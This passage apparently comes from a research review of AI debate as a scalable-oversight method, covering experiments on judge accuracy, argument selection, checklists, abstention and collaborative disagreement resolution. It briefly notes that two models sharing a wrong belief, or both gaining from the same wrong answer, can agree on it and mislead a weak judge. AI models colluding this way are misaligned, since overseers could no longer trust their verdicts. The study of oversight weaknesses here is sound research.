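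Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version with AI models only in *From Competition to Coordination*. Two copies of one model played the market maker and the adversary, without training. The market maker judged the question itself instead of predicting a person's answer. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other.

The researchers compared each model's final answers with its first ones on five sets of questions. The accuracy of Qwen models rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

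These gains don't show that the final answers were stable. Predictions of 0.42, 0.58 and 0.45 would satisfy the stopping rule even though the answer changed twice. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both models took part in good faith. They don't report whether another run with different arguments would have reached the same answer.

### Lists and maps of the arguments

A more direct remedy for missing arguments is to show the judge all of them, in a list or in a map that links each claim to the arguments for and against it. A map also makes their order matter less, since the judge can start anywhere.

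The school merger experiment provides some indirect evidence, because reading the missing arguments erased the difference between the two one-sided groups. But that pool had only seven items.

On a larger question, someone has to compile the list of arguments, and that person or AI system then controls the selection. Letting both debaters add arguments until neither wants to add more would help with omissions, but it would also reward padding. A debater arguing for Bali could list the beaches, the sand and the warm sea as three arguments. This would mislead a judge who counts arguments, so the debaters would need a way to challenge duplicates. A judge with a long list would also have to choose what to read, and people tend to choose what they already agree with.

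The detective debates would be good material for a first test. To plan them, Liu and colleagues generated two reasons to suspect and two reasons to clear each character, with two interpretations of the facts behind each reason. Half of a new group of judges could receive this list along with the debate, and the other half only the debate.

### Checklists and training

Liu and colleagues compare AI debates to courtrooms. They cite *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), in which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich documented how trial judges rely on quick intuition and proposed remedies such as checklists. Liu and colleagues report that such interventions have reduced variation between judges. They suggest that debate judges could rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict, but they did not test this.

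Reducing the variation between judges doesn't necessarily make verdicts depend less on the selection. If a checklist leads ten judges to react the same way to a transcript that omits the decisive passage, all ten may be wrong. With such a checklist, differences between judges would account for a smaller share of the variation in verdicts, and differences between debates would account for a larger share.

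General expertise and practice did little to reduce selection effects in the experiments with philosophers and with Enke's participants. Prompts that drew attention to the missing material worked better, both in the lawsuit cases and in Enke's experiment. A checklist for debate judges should therefore probably include the question of what each side would have said with one more turn. Answering it takes a minute or two per verdict, and the judge still has to guess the missing argument.

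Carro and colleagues suggest another kind of training, which is to tell judges that AI debaters argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. This could backfire if judges start treating persuasiveness as evidence of truth, because a position the debater holds can be false.

### Abstaining when unsure

Judges could also decline to decide when their confidence is low. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%. But only 27.6% of the verdicts met this threshold, so most questions would have to be settled another way.

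This rule works only if a misleading selection of arguments makes judges less confident. In the detective debates, the most confident judges did worse than the rest, so the rule would have backfired.

Disagreement between the verdicts of two separate debates may be a better reason to abstain, because it shows directly that the verdict can change with the debate or the judge. If each debate independently has a 60% chance of producing the right verdict, two debates will agree 52% of the time, and the agreed verdict will be right 69% of the time. But if a question misleads judges in every debate, the verdicts will agree and nobody will abstain.

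### Narrowing the disagreement first

The measures described so far keep the two sides opposed until the end. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI models try to settle their dispute before a judge decides. The models start with different answers and have up to five turns, stopping once they agree. In each turn, a model reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step they disagree on, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.

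The experiment used 620 very hard questions on which the two models had initially disagreed and one of them was right. Two much weaker AI models served as judges. Averaged over all the set-ups, the results were:

| Basis for the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's own knowledge | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Arguments after the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
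| The first answer of whichever model was right more often | 64.6% |

The method beat debate by 13 points, but always trusting the stronger model's first answer would have done slightly better, without any exchange or judge.

The judge also had very little influence. The models reached agreement on about 98% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether or not it was right. It had only 12 disputes to settle, so the experiment hardly tests whether a narrower dispute is easier to judge. In a separate comparison, the method scored about 6 points higher than debate with the weakest judges and about 3 points lower with stronger ones.

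When the models agree, the outcome depends less on which arguments persuade the judge and more on which ones persuade the other model. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, but models that share a false belief, or that both gain from the same wrong answer, can easily agree on it.

Jiang and colleagues leave a version with assigned positions to future work. That version might suit human judges better, because the models would narrow the dispute but still have to argue both sides of what remained. The judge would read a short debate about one point, though it would still matter whether the models had picked the right one.

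### Comparing the measures with human judges

To show that a measure makes verdicts depend less on the selection, researchers would have to make two debates from the same argument pool, give them to different people and count how often the verdict changes, with and without the measure. Higher accuracy alone wouldn't show this. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on the closely related question of how much small changes in the input affect the results of oversight methods with human participants.

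Such a test would be expensive but feasible. Suppose the verdict changes on 30% of questions without the measure and on 20% with it. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference would need about 290 pairs of verdicts in each condition, or nearly 1,200 verdicts in all. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from human judges in 2024.
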